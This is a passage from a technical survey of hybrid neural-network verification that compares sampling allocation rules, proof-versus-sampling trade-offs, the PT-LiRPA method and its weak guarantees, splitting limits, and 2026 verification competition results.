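- The sensitivity rule gives the whole batch to the subproblem where that gain is largest.
- The local rule gives the whole batch to the subproblem whose own estimate has the largest variance.

Their example of an aircraft flap controller shows how the rules can lead to different choices. One path to an error requires two independent conditions. After 1,000 samples each, their estimated probabilities are 0.489 and 0.088, which the tool multiplies. The first estimate has the larger variance, so the local rule selects it. But the multiplication scales an error in the first estimate by only 0.088 and an error in the second by 0.489, so one more sample of the second condition helps about ten times as much as one more of the first. The gradient rule gives the second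 condition 91% of the batch.

These are the times needed to reach a target standard error with batches of 10,000:

| Program and target | Even split | Local | Sensitivity | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo autopilot, 10⁻³ | over 30 min | 235 s | 125 s | 139 s |
| Heart-fibrillation risk, second assertion, 10⁻⁶ | 309 s | over 30 min | 16 s | 24 s |
| Heart-fibrillation risk, third assertion, 10⁻³ | 58 s | 9 s | 12 s | 23 s |
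| Coronary risk, first assertion, 10⁻⁸ | over 30 min | over 30 min | 346 s | 451 s |

The sensitivity rule is the best choice overall, and it suits networks well because a network's failure rate is a weighted sum over the parts. The gain from one more sample is therefore w_i² p_i(1 − p_i) / n_i², and always giving the next sample to the part with the largest gain leads to the optimal allocation. The local rule ignores the sizes of the parts. In the illustration above, it would end up giving 47 samples to the second part and 9,953 to the third, with a standard error of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, not much better than plain sampling.

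The tool records a variance of zero both when its solver has found an exact answer and when all the samples happened to agree. To keep chance agreement from ending the sampling, Borges and colleagues divide two thirds of each subproblem's samples among its boxes in proportion to size times variance, and the other third evenly. Without a proof for the first part of the illustration, this rule would give that part 1,111 samples and raise the standard error to 9.3 × 10⁻⁵, only 25% above the optimum. That is a small increase in exchange for a check on the largest part. But even if none of the 1,111 samples failed, the first part could still add up to 0.0037 to the failure rate, which is more than the whole estimate.

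### Bias from reusing samples

An adaptive rule can make an estimate worse as it collects more data. If 100 small parts each have a failure rate of 0.01 and each gets 50 pilot samples, about 60% of the parts will show no failures. The other 40% will show at least one, so their estimated failure rates will be at least 0.02, twice the true rate. The overestimates and underestimates cancel on average, so the pilot estimate of the total is unbiased.

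If the verifier follows the variance formula, it sends all further samples to the parts where it found failures. The estimates for those parts fall to the correct value of 0.01, while the estimates for the parts without observed failures stay at zero. The total ends up about 60% too low, yet the standard error is small because the estimated variance of the parts without observed failures is also zero.

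Choosing the cuts from a sample causes a similar error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples fail, and a regression tree encloses each failure in its own box with 0.0001 of the region's volume. If the verifier reuses the same samples to estimate each box's failure rate, it gets 1 for the ten small boxes and 0 for every other box. Its estimate for the whole region is then 0.001 instead of 0.01.

The remedy is again to draw a fresh sample for the final estimate, which takes few extra runs. If the pilot uses 10% of the budget, discarding its samples raises the standard error by about 5%.

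### Sharing the error probability

A report with many parts does not always have to divide δ among them. Hoeffding's inequality covers the weighted sum as a whole:

Pr(|error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε² / Σ(w_i² / n_i))

This bound ignores the failure rates, so it is loose when failures are rare. In the illustration with a proof and optimal allocation, it guarantees with 99% confidence that the error is below 0.0024, which is 32 standard errors. The bound is tightest when each part's sample is proportional to its size, so the allocation that minimizes the standard error loosens it slightly. A bound that uses the variance, such as Bernstein's inequality, avoids much of this conflict.

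The verifier must divide the error probability δ when it makes a separate claim about each part, such as an upper bound for every part where it saw no failures. With k parts, each claim gets δ/k. If the user wants only the total, adding these separate bounds gives a much looser limit than necessary. For example, if sampling finds no failures in 10,000 undecided parts of equal size, adding 10,000 separate bounds at δ = 0.01 gives an upper limit about 30,000 times larger than pooling the parts and applying the zero-failure bound once. The verifier should therefore pool the parts where it expects no failures, sample them in proportion to size, and fix the pool before it draws the final sample.

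Repeated checks also use up error probability. A tool that checks its result after every batch, and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, has many chances to stop on a lucky sample. It can allow the k-th check an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), which keeps the total at most δ however many checks it makes.

### When a proof takes less time than sampling

Suppose a part of size w contains no failures. After n clean samples, the zero-failure bound limits its contribution to the region's failure rate to w·ln(1/δ)/n. Bringing the contribution below ε therefore takes

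n = w·ln(1/δ) / ε

samples. As a second illustration, let w = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, and let the verifier run the network 100,000 times per second:

| Limit ε on the part's contribution | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 414 | 0.004 s |
| 10⁻⁴ | 41,400 | 0.4 s |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 million | 41 s |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 billion | 11.5 hours |

Let S be the sampling time. A proof attempt that takes T seconds and succeeds with probability q saves time on average when

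T < q·S

because trying the proof first takes T seconds, plus S seconds if it fails. With an even chance of success, an attempt is worth up to about 20 seconds for a limit of 10⁻⁶ and almost six hours for 10⁻⁹. For a limit of 10⁻² it is hardly ever worthwhile. The tolerance matters more than anything else here, so a hybrid verifier should ask for it before choosing a method.

This rule undervalues proof in two ways. It gives a failed proof attempt no value, although branch and bound usually proves some of the smaller boxes. It also treats 99% confidence in a tiny failure rate as equal to certainty that the rate is zero. A user who needs ε = 0 cannot rely on sampling.

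Proof is less useful if the user wants only a small standard error. In the first illustration, the 558,000 plain samples that match the optimal allocation take less than six seconds at this speed, so a proof of the first part that takes longer than that saves no time.

Exact counting follows a slightly different rule because it can remove the variance from a part with mixed results. If a part contributes a share r of the sum Σ w_i √(p_i(1 − p_i)), counting it exactly is worthwhile when it takes less than 1 − (1 − r)² of the total time. The third part of the first illustration contributes 62% of the sum, so counting it could take up to 85% of the time and still be worthwhile. But the whole sample takes only a tenth of a second, and no counter would finish in 85 milliseconds. Exact counting makes sense only when sampling would take a very long time.

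### Rules for switching methods

The break-even rule depends on q and T, which the verifier can only estimate. Researchers in software testing faced the same problem when choosing between running another random test and calling a constraint solver.

Kong, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Concolic Testing for Hybrid Systems*, studied systems in which software controls a physical process, such as room heating or water treatment. They proved a condition under which mixing symbolic reasoning with sampling beats random sampling alone. Let θ be the true failure rate, and suppose a method finds a failure with probability θ^α per sample. Random sampling has α = 1. A method with a smaller α gives at least as much confidence from the same results, because a sample without a failure is stronger evidence of a low failure rate when the method is better at finding failures.

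The theorem ignores running time and depends on a value of α that nobody can check. If α were 0.5, about 4,600 guided samples with no failures would be enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶, whereas random sampling needs 4.6 million. But a guided search can miss isolated pockets of failures, so a verifier should not count the search's clean results as evidence of a low failure rate.

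Their rule for choosing a method does include time. Let c_t be the time for one random sample, c_s the time for one solver call, and q the chance that a sample reaches a new state of the system. The rule is to keep sampling while

c_t / q < c_s

The tool estimates q, the probability that the next sample reaches something new, as (n + 1)/(m + n + 2), where n samples reached something new and m did not. If nothing new has turned up, q is 1/(m + 2), and the tool switches to the solver once c_t(m + 2) reaches c_s, where c_t is the time per sample and c_s is the predicted time for a solver call. It therefore samples for about as long as one solver call would take. If the call succeeds in the predicted time, the total time is at most about twice what the faster method would have taken alone.

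The weak point was the prediction of solving time. Kong and colleagues fitted a formula in which solving time grows 5.6-fold with each unit of length, but real times were often much longer. Two strategies that used the solver to find whole paths found no failures in any of the four test systems, because most of the ten-minute limit passed before the solver returned its first answer. A third strategy, which used the solver for only one step at a time, found failures in all four. It took 4 seconds on a navigation system, compared with 92 for random sampling, and 65 seconds on the water system, compared with 102. A time limit on each solver call would at least have left the remaining minutes for sampling.

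Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Towards optimal concolic testing*, defined the best strategy for covering all the code in a program as the one with the lowest expected effort. They modeled testing as a Markov decision process, in which each action takes some effort and leads to the next state with known probabilities. The state is the set of lines covered so far, and each action is either a random test or a solver call for a particular path. The number of states grows exponentially with program length, so they could compute the best strategy only for artificial models with 5 to 20 locations.

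For real programs, they use a greedy rule that chooses the action expected to cover the most new lines of code per unit of time. In their worked example, after eight random tests have followed the same path, another random test is expected to cover 0.24 new lines in one unit of time. A solver call is expected to cover 1.14 new lines in four units, or 0.285 per unit, so the rule switches to the solver.

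On artificial models with 20 locations, the greedy rule took 4.8 times the optimal effort, while the best existing strategy took 12.7 times. On 20 numerical functions written in C, the greedy rule covered 72.6% of the instructions in five minutes, compared with 65.5% for random testing. After 30 minutes the gap had narrowed to 76.9% against 74.0%. The search strategies of the symbolic tool KLEE stayed below 37%, but Wang and colleagues had picked the functions with the lowest coverage in an earlier study that used KLEE.

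The greedy rule's mix of methods varied widely between functions. In 30 minutes, it made 302 solver calls and ran three random tests on one function, but made no solver calls and ran 32,337 random tests on another. A fixed split of the time would have suited neither function. The rule also has to be quick to compute, as the DigFuzz experiments showed.

In *Selective concolic testing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict how solvable a constraint is and how long it will take to solve, then use the predictions to decide which inputs to treat symbolically. They found that this increased coverage per unit of time on floating-point programs.

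For a hybrid network verifier, the reward is the share of the region that a proof would settle. The greedy rule then ranks each undecided part by

q_i·w_i / T_i

or the chance of success times the size, divided by the time. The verifier PV, which takes the most probable box first, in effect assumes that q and T are the same for every box.

### An order for the methods

Charon, a yes/no verifier from Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization + Abstraction*, attacks each part before trying to prove it safe:

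1. A gradient attack looks for the input where the correct class has the smallest lead. If the lead is zero or negative, Charon reports a failure and stops.
2. Otherwise, a learned policy chooses how to bound the outputs. It can use intervals, which are fast, or zonotopes, symmetric polytopes that are slower but usually fit better. It also chooses how many of these shapes to use at once.
3. If the proof fails, the policy picks a feature and cuts the part somewhere between its centre and the point that the attack found. Charon then repeats the procedure on both pieces.

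The policy takes only four numbers as input: the distance from the centre to the attack's best point, the correct class's lead there, the size of the gradient there, and the average side length of the part. A small lead suggests that only tight bounds will work. Anderson and colleagues trained the policy on 12 properties of an aircraft network to minimize the total time. A property that Charon failed to settle within 700 seconds counted as 1,400 seconds. A larger penalty would have favoured slower, more precise proofs.

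On 585 problems with image networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, a verifier with a fixed splitting rule. The attack clearly helped, because Charon found failures in 123 problems and ReluVal found none. ReluVal also solved just 35% to 70% of the problems Charon proved safe, but this is weaker evidence for the learned policy, because the two tools also compute bounds differently and the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

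A successful attack ends a yes/no query. In a quantitative query, it only rules out R = 1, and the verifier still has to measure the failures. A hybrid should therefore use a different order:

1. Run bound propagation once on the whole region. This is quick, and a success proves that R is 1.
2. Draw a pilot sample of about 1,000 inputs. If dozens of them fail and the user accepts a tolerance of 0.01, plain sampling can finish the job with 26,500 runs.
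3. If the pilot finds no failures, run an attack. A success shows that a proof of the whole region is impossible, and the failing input suggests where to cut.
4. Split the region and try to prove the parts, starting with those that promise the most settled volume per second.
5. Use exact counting only on small parts where both the proof and the search for failures have come up empty.
6. Draw a fresh sample from the undecided parts, with the pilot's failure rates as a guide to the allocation.

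Charon's attack is also useful in step 4, because if it finds a failure in a part, the verifier can skip the safety proof there and either split the part or leave it to sampling. For a policy trained for this purpose, the share of the region still undecided at the time limit would be a better score than the time to a yes/no answer, because a fast yes/no answer is no longer the goal.

Recent yes/no verifiers also choose the next part adaptively. The tool Oliva, from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), first visits the parts that look most likely to contain a failure. This greedy order can get stuck in one branch, so a second version sometimes visits parts that look less likely to fail. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a method like Monte Carlo tree search, which also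 balances promising parts against rarely visited ones. A quantitative verifier can use a similar balance, but it should nearly reverse the order and favor large parts that look safe, since a proof can settle those.

### When to stop splitting

Let u be the share of the region still undecided and B the number of seconds left. If the failure rate within the undecided part stays about the same, the error of the final estimate is proportional to u/√B. Another second of proof is worthwhile if it settles more than 1/(2B) of the undecided part. With 60 seconds left, for example, the proofs must settle at least 0.8% of it per second. If the proofs remove only safe inputs and failures remain rare, the error is proportional to √(u/B), and the required rate doubles.

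The two intervals that Boetius and colleagues reported for PV on aircraft network 4-3 imply that the undecided share fell roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the time. If that pattern held throughout, the best split would be one third of the time for proofs and two thirds for sampling. The exact split hardly matters, since giving proofs anywhere from a tenth to two thirds of the time keeps the error within 20% of the smallest possible. This extrapolates from two measurements on one network, and it applies only to the estimate, not to the sound interval.

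Each proof attempt also needs a time limit, and the break-even time q·S is a natural choice. Stopping early wastes less if the verifier keeps its unfinished work. The method in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the unresolved subproblems when time runs out, and later queries start from them. This generally makes verification much faster, but can slow it down when the saved list grows too long.

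It would help to know in advance which attempts will succeed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, predict something close to this for verifiers that split on the signs of ReLU units. The lower bound on the correct class's lead usually rises with every split, and the proof succeeds once it is positive, so their tool BMiner draws a straight line through the values seen so far. If the bound was b₀ at the start and is b_t after t splits, the predicted number of splits is

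t·b₀ / (b₀ − b_t)

A bound that rises from −6 to −4 in four splits should reach zero after 12 splits in total. BMiner jumps to that point, checks it and corrects the prediction if necessary.

On 500 problems with five image networks, this cut the average time by 17% to 29% compared with αβ-CROWN, a leading yes/no verifier. The largest slowdown was 17%. Most of the gain came from branches that needed many splits, because there was more to skip.

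BMiner gives a hybrid verifier only limited help in choosing where to attempt proofs. It predicts how many more splits a branch needs, but does not identify which parts of the input region are provable or measure how much of the region a branch covers. In a part that contains a failure, the bound can never become positive, but it can rise for a while, and extrapolating that rise in a straight line wrongly predicts that the proof will succeed.

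The same calculation could still be useful for boxes. A verifier could compare the bound on a box with the bounds on its two halves to predict how many more rounds of halving a proof needs. If it predicts three, the proof involves at most eight smaller boxes and is worth trying. Twenty rounds could produce about a million, so the verifier would do better to sample the original box instead.

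## Using samples inside the proof to tighten its bounds

Most hybrid verifiers assign each part of a region to one method, so sampling errors affect only the undecided parts. Another kind combines the methods at every hidden unit by estimating the range of the unit's values from random samples and using that range in an otherwise ordinary bound-propagation proof. This tightens the output bounds, but a wrong range for a single unit can invalidate the result for the whole region.

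### How bounds loosen from layer to layer

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a small example with two features, x from −2 to 2 and y from −1 to 3. The network has two hidden layers of two units each. Writing z for a unit's sum before the ReLU step, the network is

z₁ = 2x + y

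z₂ = −3x + 4y

z₃ = 4·ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂)

z₄ = 2·ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

output = −2·ReLU(z₃) + ReLU(z₄)

Interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges of z₁ and z₂, because each is a weighted sum of features that vary freely. It overestimates z₃, whose interval reaches 28 although its true maximum is 22. Reaching 28 would require z₁ = 7 and z₂ ≤ 0, but z₁ is 7 only at the corner (2, 3), where z₂ is 6. At the output, the interval runs from −56 to 32, which is 70% wider than the true range of −33 to 18.9. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda point out in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks* that this problem grows with depth.

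CROWN's linear bounds lose less, but they still need a range for each hidden unit. If a unit's sum lies between l < 0 and u > 0, CROWN uses the line

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

and a range that is too wide puts this line too high. With interval ranges for the hidden units, CROWN bounds the output between −42 and 24.3. With the true ranges, the lower bound would rise to −34.6. Finding the true ranges is in general as hard as verifying the network, so Marzari and colleagues estimate them.

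### PT-LiRPA

Their method, PT-LiRPA, works as follows:

1. Draw n inputs uniformly from the region and run the network on all of them.
2. Record the smallest and largest sum at each hidden unit.
3. Widen each range by a margin, to allow for values that the sample missed.
4. Compute linear output bounds from these ranges, as CROWN does.
5. If the lower bound on the correct class's lead is positive, report the region as robust. Otherwise split it and repeat.

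A gradient attack also looks for failures before the first step and between splits. In the example, 10,000 samples gave these ranges:

| Sum | True range | Interval arithmetic | Samples | Samples with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | −5 to 7 | −5 to 7 | −4.96 to 6.97 | −5.02 to 6.99 |
| z₂ | −10 to 18 | −10 to 18 | −9.91 to 17.98 | −10.00 to 18.10 |
| z₃ | −36 to 22 | −36 to 28 | −35.96 to 21.90 | −36.21 to 22.28 |
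| z₄ | 0 to 20 | 0 to 32 | 0 to 19.91 | 0 to 19.92 |

The last column gives output bounds of −34.9 and 24.3, so the lower bound is almost as tight as the true ranges would allow. But two of the eight limits are wrong even with the margin. At the corner (2, 3), z₁ is 7 and z₄ is 20, both above their supposed maximums. The output bounds are still correct here because the linear bounds leave some slack.

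### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem uses tolerance limits, which follow the same reasoning as the bound for a sample without failures. If a share γ of the region gives a unit a value above the sample's maximum, n samples all miss that share with probability (1 − γ)ⁿ. For a network with m hidden units, the theorem allows each unit a share of γ/m and requires

n ≥ ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / ln(1 − γ/m) ≈ m·ln(m/δ) / γ

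samples per unit. The linear bound then holds on at least a share 1 − γ of the region, with error probability at most δ.

For γ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the four-unit example needs about 24,000 samples per unit. Marzari and colleagues write that 10,000 are enough, but their formula gives only 71% confidence for that number. A network with 1,024 hidden units needs 11.8 million samples per unit. A "robust" verdict means only that the failure rate is at most 0.001. Plain sampling establishes this with the same confidence from 4,600 runs without a failure, so the first theorem takes far more computation and offers no stronger guarantee.

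The second theorem covers every input in the region. It uses extreme value theory, which estimates how far the true minimum lies below the smallest value in a sample. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest values, the lower limit becomes

Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − δ₁)^(−a) − 1)

with a matching formula for the upper limit. Here δ₁ is the error probability for one limit, and a describes how quickly values thin out near the extreme. PT-LiRPA estimates a from the sample. The theorem states that the resulting linear bound holds for all inputs with probability at least 1 − 2mδ₁.

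This rests on stronger assumptions. The samples must be independent and uniform, and there must be enough of them for the extreme values to follow a particular limiting distribution. No formula gives the number needed. The limiting distribution also requires a smooth function, which a ReLU network is not. Marzari and colleagues suggest splitting every unit whose sum can change sign, so that the network is linear on each piece, but splitting all of them would bring back the exponential number of activation patterns.

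The published margin also appears to have the wrong exponent. It uses −a, but the theorem assumes that the chance of a value within t of the minimum grows like t^a, which gives −1/a. With −a, the margin is large enough with probability (1 − δ₁)^(a²) instead of 1 − δ₁. For a first-layer unit that combines five features, a = 5, so the error probability is about 25 times the stated value.

With many features, the samples may never get near the extremes. For example, a first-layer unit that adds or subtracts 784 pixel changes with equal weights, each change being between −1 and 1, has a true maximum of 784. The sum of random changes has a standard deviation of only 16, so the largest of 350,000 samples is typically about 75, less than a tenth of the maximum. With this many samples, the margins on Marzari and colleagues' digit networks averaged about 8% of the observed extreme, far too little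 to fill the gap.

They chose 350,000 samples partly because the ranges had nearly stopped changing by then. In the 784-pixel example, going from 300,000 to 350,000 samples also raises the maximum by less than 1%, but the maximum is still far too low. Interval arithmetic solves this problem for the first layer because it gives the exact range there, but deeper layers have no such simple remedy.

### Larger certified radii

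The first main experiment measured the certified radius, the largest change per pixel for which a method reports an image as robust. These are averages over ten images per network:

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| Digits, 3 layers, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
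| Digits, 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PROVEN is an earlier method that adds probabilistic reasoning to linear bounds. Randomized smoothing certifies a modified classifier that averages over noisy copies of its input, so its radii don't apply to the original classifier. PT-LiRPA's radii were 1.6 to 3.6 times CROWN's on these networks, and 1.4 to 1.9 times those of three newer versions of CROWN with tighter sound bounds.

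A larger radius is an improvement only if it is correct. The comparison omits the smallest change at which an attack succeeds, a figure that could have exposed radii that are too large. The best check used one image on the two-layer network, where an exact solver could compute the true output ranges. PT-LiRPA's bounds contained the true range for all ten outputs and were tighter than those of α-CROWN, one of the newer versions. Errors in hidden ranges therefore need not make the final bounds wrong, but one image is very little evidence for a claim of 99% confidence.

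That claim also conflicts with another result in the paper. With 1,024 hidden units, 99% confidence for the whole network requires a δ₁ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. But when Marzari and colleagues varied the confidence on the two-layer network, PT-LiRPA gave tighter bounds than α-CROWN only when δ₁ was 0.005 or more, because the margins grew too large at smaller values. With δ₁ = 0.005 and 1,024 units, 1 − 2mδ₁ is below zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The reported gains seem to depend on 99% confidence for each limit separately, a much weaker claim.

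### Competition benchmarks

Marzari and colleagues also added PT-LiRPA to αβ-CROWN and ran both versions on problems from the 2022 and 2023 neural network verification competitions:

| Benchmark | Features | αβ-CROWN: safe, unsafe, unknown | Time | With PT-LiRPA: safe, unsafe, unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 5 | 42, 3, 0 | 26 s | 42, 3, 0 | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 15, 17, 0 | 90 s | 15, 17, 0 | 92 s |
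| CIFAR-10 with uneven lighting | 16 | 69, 1, 2 | 1,554 s | 71, 1, 0 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 15, 3, 6 | 1,430 s | 21, 3, 0 | 426 s |

On the first two benchmarks, PT-LiRPA's verdicts match those of αβ-CROWN, a sound verifier, which is encouraging. Its advantage comes from the last two, where it called eight more regions safe. No proof confirms those eight verdicts, and six of them are on the benchmark with the most features, where sampled ranges are least reliable. Those six regions also account for much of the time saved. If αβ-CROWN ran to its 200-second limit on each, they took 1,200 of its 1,430 seconds.

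Splitting weakens the guarantee further because PT-LiRPA estimates new ranges for every part. With k parts, the error probability can reach 2kmδ₁, but Marzari and colleagues leave out k and state a confidence of 1 − 2mδ₁ for the whole run.

### Zero failures or very few

Downing and Bultan used symbolic analysis mainly to distinguish zero failures from very few. PT-LiRPA loses this ability, and its published ranges for the small example show how.

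Suppose a third layer had a unit that computes ReLU(ReLU(z₄) − 19.95), with a weight large enough to make the wrong class win whenever the unit is on. The unit is on only near the corner (2, 3), in 0.0013% of the region. PT-LiRPA estimated the maximum of z₄ at 19.92, so with the same samples it would treat the new unit as always off. It would then drop the unit from the proof and compute the same bounds as for a network without it. PT-LiRPA would therefore give the verdict "robust" both to a fully robust network and to the same network with this unit added, even though the second network fails near the corner.

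A sample of 10,000 inputs misses that pocket 88% of the time, whichever method uses it. When that happens, plain sampling shows only that p is probably below 0.0005, while PT-LiRPA reports that no failures exist. The stronger claim comes from the assumption about extreme values, since the samples give both methods the same information.

A sound verifier can also fail to certify the robust network, because interval arithmetic allows z₄ to reach 32. It then leaves the region undecided, whereas PT-LiRPA's error can produce a false verdict. A hybrid that keeps proved and sampled results separate still treats regions that PT-LiRPA reports as robust, and boxes that ε-ProVe accepts, as undecided.

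PT-LiRPA can still help a sound verifier decide which parts to try to prove. If its bounds fail to certify a part even with narrow ranges, a proof with wider ranges will probably fail too, so the verifier can split the part or sample it instead.

### Sampling from probability boxes

Goubault and Putot address a different uncertainty, where the distribution of the inputs is only partly known. A probability box, or p-box, describes this with two curves that bound the probability that a feature is at most v, for every value v. For example, one p-box can cover all normal distributions with a mean between 0 and 1.

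*A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) approximates each p-box by a list of weighted intervals, which may overlap. Combining one interval per feature gives a box, whose weight is the product of the intervals' weights if the features are independent. The method propagates every box through the network as a zonotope. The probability that the output has a given property is at least the total weight of the boxes whose outputs all have it, and at most the total weight of the boxes whose outputs might have it.

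These bounds are guaranteed for every distribution in the p-box, but they can be loose. In a small example with a true probability of 0.25, using 100 intervals per feature gave bounds of 0.25 and 0.26. Plain intervals, which don't preserve the dependencies between units, gave 0.05 and 0.52. For ACAS Xu network 2-9, the zonotopes bounded the probability of a violation between 0 and 0.077, even with 600,000 boxes. ProbStar gave 0.001.

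In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) push sample points through the network instead of sets. They prove that the results represent the output uncertainty accurately if the points cover the input p-boxes densely enough, and they derive error bounds. The zonotope bounds are guaranteed at any resolution, but the sampled results are guaranteed only if the covering is dense enough and the remaining error is allowed for. PT-LiRPA's guarantee depends instead on which random samples are drawn.

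Without such an allowance, sampling can miss the extremes. *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2016) notes that, for engineering models too, random sampling is more efficient than working through every combination of intervals, but its bounds are not conservative.

Chwiałkowski and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, both as a verifier and as a partial check on how loose the set-based bounds are. The same check also works for hidden units. A unit's true range contains its sampled range, before any margin is added, and lies within its sound range. If the sampled and sound ranges nearly agree, tighter bounds on that unit cannot help much. If they are far apart, the unit may be worth splitting or analyzing with a slower method.

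A verifier can also use samples to choose a bound for a solver to prove. Marzari and colleagues describe earlier tools that fit lines to samples of a complicated activation function, then use a solver to certify that the lines never cross it. A poor sample can make verification slower or the bounds looser, but the proof remains sound.

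## Limits set by network size and input dimension

The exact half of a hybrid verifier proves parts of a region safe or unsafe and measures how large those parts are. Both tasks get harder as the network gains units and as more input features vary. Yes/no verifiers can now prove some properties of a network with 138 million parameters. But on large networks they cut the region into parts whose sizes are hard to compute, so little of this progress helps to measure R.

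### Unstable units

Bound propagation introduces no error at a ReLU unit that stays on, or stays off, throughout a part of the input region. Errors come from unstable units, whose sums can be either negative or positive there. If a unit's sum ranges from −1 to 1, CROWN's upper line is at 0.5 when the sum is 0, but the true output is 0. The output bound adds up such errors as if one input could cause the largest error in every unit at once. Larger perturbations make more units unstable, and larger networks have more units that can become unstable.

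*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows that the errors of interval arithmetic compound with depth. If one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and the next adds the two results, the final interval is twice as wide as it should be. Ten layers that each repeated the first layer's calculation would make the intervals 32 times too wide. CROWN avoids this error but still loses accuracy at each unstable unit.

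### Splitting on inputs

Smaller boxes have fewer unstable units, but halving the range of each of d features once gives 2^d boxes. In a region with 784 varying pixels, a million boxes are enough to halve the ranges of only 20. Halving those 20 shrinks the range of a first-layer unit that weights all pixels equally by 1.3%.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the undecided share u when a region contains failures. However tight the bounds are, a box stays undecided if the border between the classes runs through it. Let the sides of each box be a share s of the region's sides. A smooth border crosses about C·s^(−(d−1)) boxes, where C depends on its shape, and each box fills s^d of the region. Therefore

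u ≈ C·s^(−(d−1))·s^d = C·s

The running time T grows with the number of boxes on the border, which gives

u ∝ T^(−1/(d−1))

For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, this predicts that u falls with the fourth root of the time. PV's two intervals for network 4-3 fit this closely, although two measurements on one network can't confirm it.

| Features that vary | Boxes after halving each feature once | Increase in time needed to halve u |
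|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2-fold |
| 5 | 32 | 16-fold |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1,024-fold |
| 22 | 4.2 million | 2.1-million-fold |
| 784 | 10^236 | 5 × 10^235-fold |

The standard error of a sample is inversely proportional to the square root of the sampling time, whatever the number of features. With four or more features, further splitting therefore narrows the sound interval more slowly than sampling narrows the statistical interval. Features that hardly affect the output don't count towards d, so some networks will do better than the table suggests.

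A region without failures contains no border between safe and failing inputs, so splitting can finish once the boxes are small enough for the bounds to prove each one safe. This is one reason yes/no verification works on larger problems than measuring R does.

### Splitting on ReLU units

On large networks, verifiers usually split on the sign of an unstable unit's sum. This makes the unit linear in each part, no matter how many input features vary. Making k splits can still produce 2^k parts, but the verifier can start with the units that cause the most error.

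Such a split may not tighten the bounds much by itself, as *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks in feedback systems, explains. Bound propagation treats each unit separately, so it makes no use of the split's condition elsewhere in the network. The method β-CROWN adds the condition with a multiplier. Let m(x) be the correct class's lead, and let z(x) be the sum of the split unit. In the part where z(x) ≥ 0, any β ≥ 0 satisfies

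m(x) ≥ m(x) − β·z(x)

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound on the lead in that part. Suppose x runs from −1 to 1, the lead is x + 0.5 and the unit's sum is x. The lead falls to −0.5 at x = −1, but with β = 1 the right-hand side is x + 0.5 − x = 0.5 everywhere, which proves the part with x ≥ 0 safe. β-CROWN searches for the multipliers that give the best bound.

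The price is that the parts are no longer boxes, because a cut on a first-layer unit runs diagonally. Take features between 0 and 1 and positive weights a_i. The share of inputs with Σ a_i x_i ≤ b is

(1 / (d!·a₁·…·a_d)) Σ_v (−1)^|v| (b − a·v)^d

where the sum runs over the corners v of the box with a·v ≤ b, and |v| is the number of ones in v. For x + y ≤ 1.5, this is (1.5² − 0.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 0.875. With 784 pixels, there can be up to 10^236 corners to add. Further cuts make the shape more complicated, and a cut on a deeper unit can have many bends.

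Proving parts of the input region correct doesn't improve the estimate of R if the verifier has to measure those parts by drawing random inputs and counting how many fall inside them. Running the network on the same inputs would already show which ones fail. If the proved parts cover the whole region, R is 1 and their sizes aren't needed. Otherwise, they help only if the verifier has another way to measure the remainder and draw inputs from it. On large networks, exact reasoning therefore adds little to a hybrid unless it proves the whole region.

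### What yes/no verifiers solved in 2026

The annual verification competition is the best evidence of what these tools can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on the same set of problems. The winner, αβ-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Almost a third of those queries concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and αβ-CROWN settled 91% of the rest.

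These are αβ-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Input features | Queries | Proved | Failure found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
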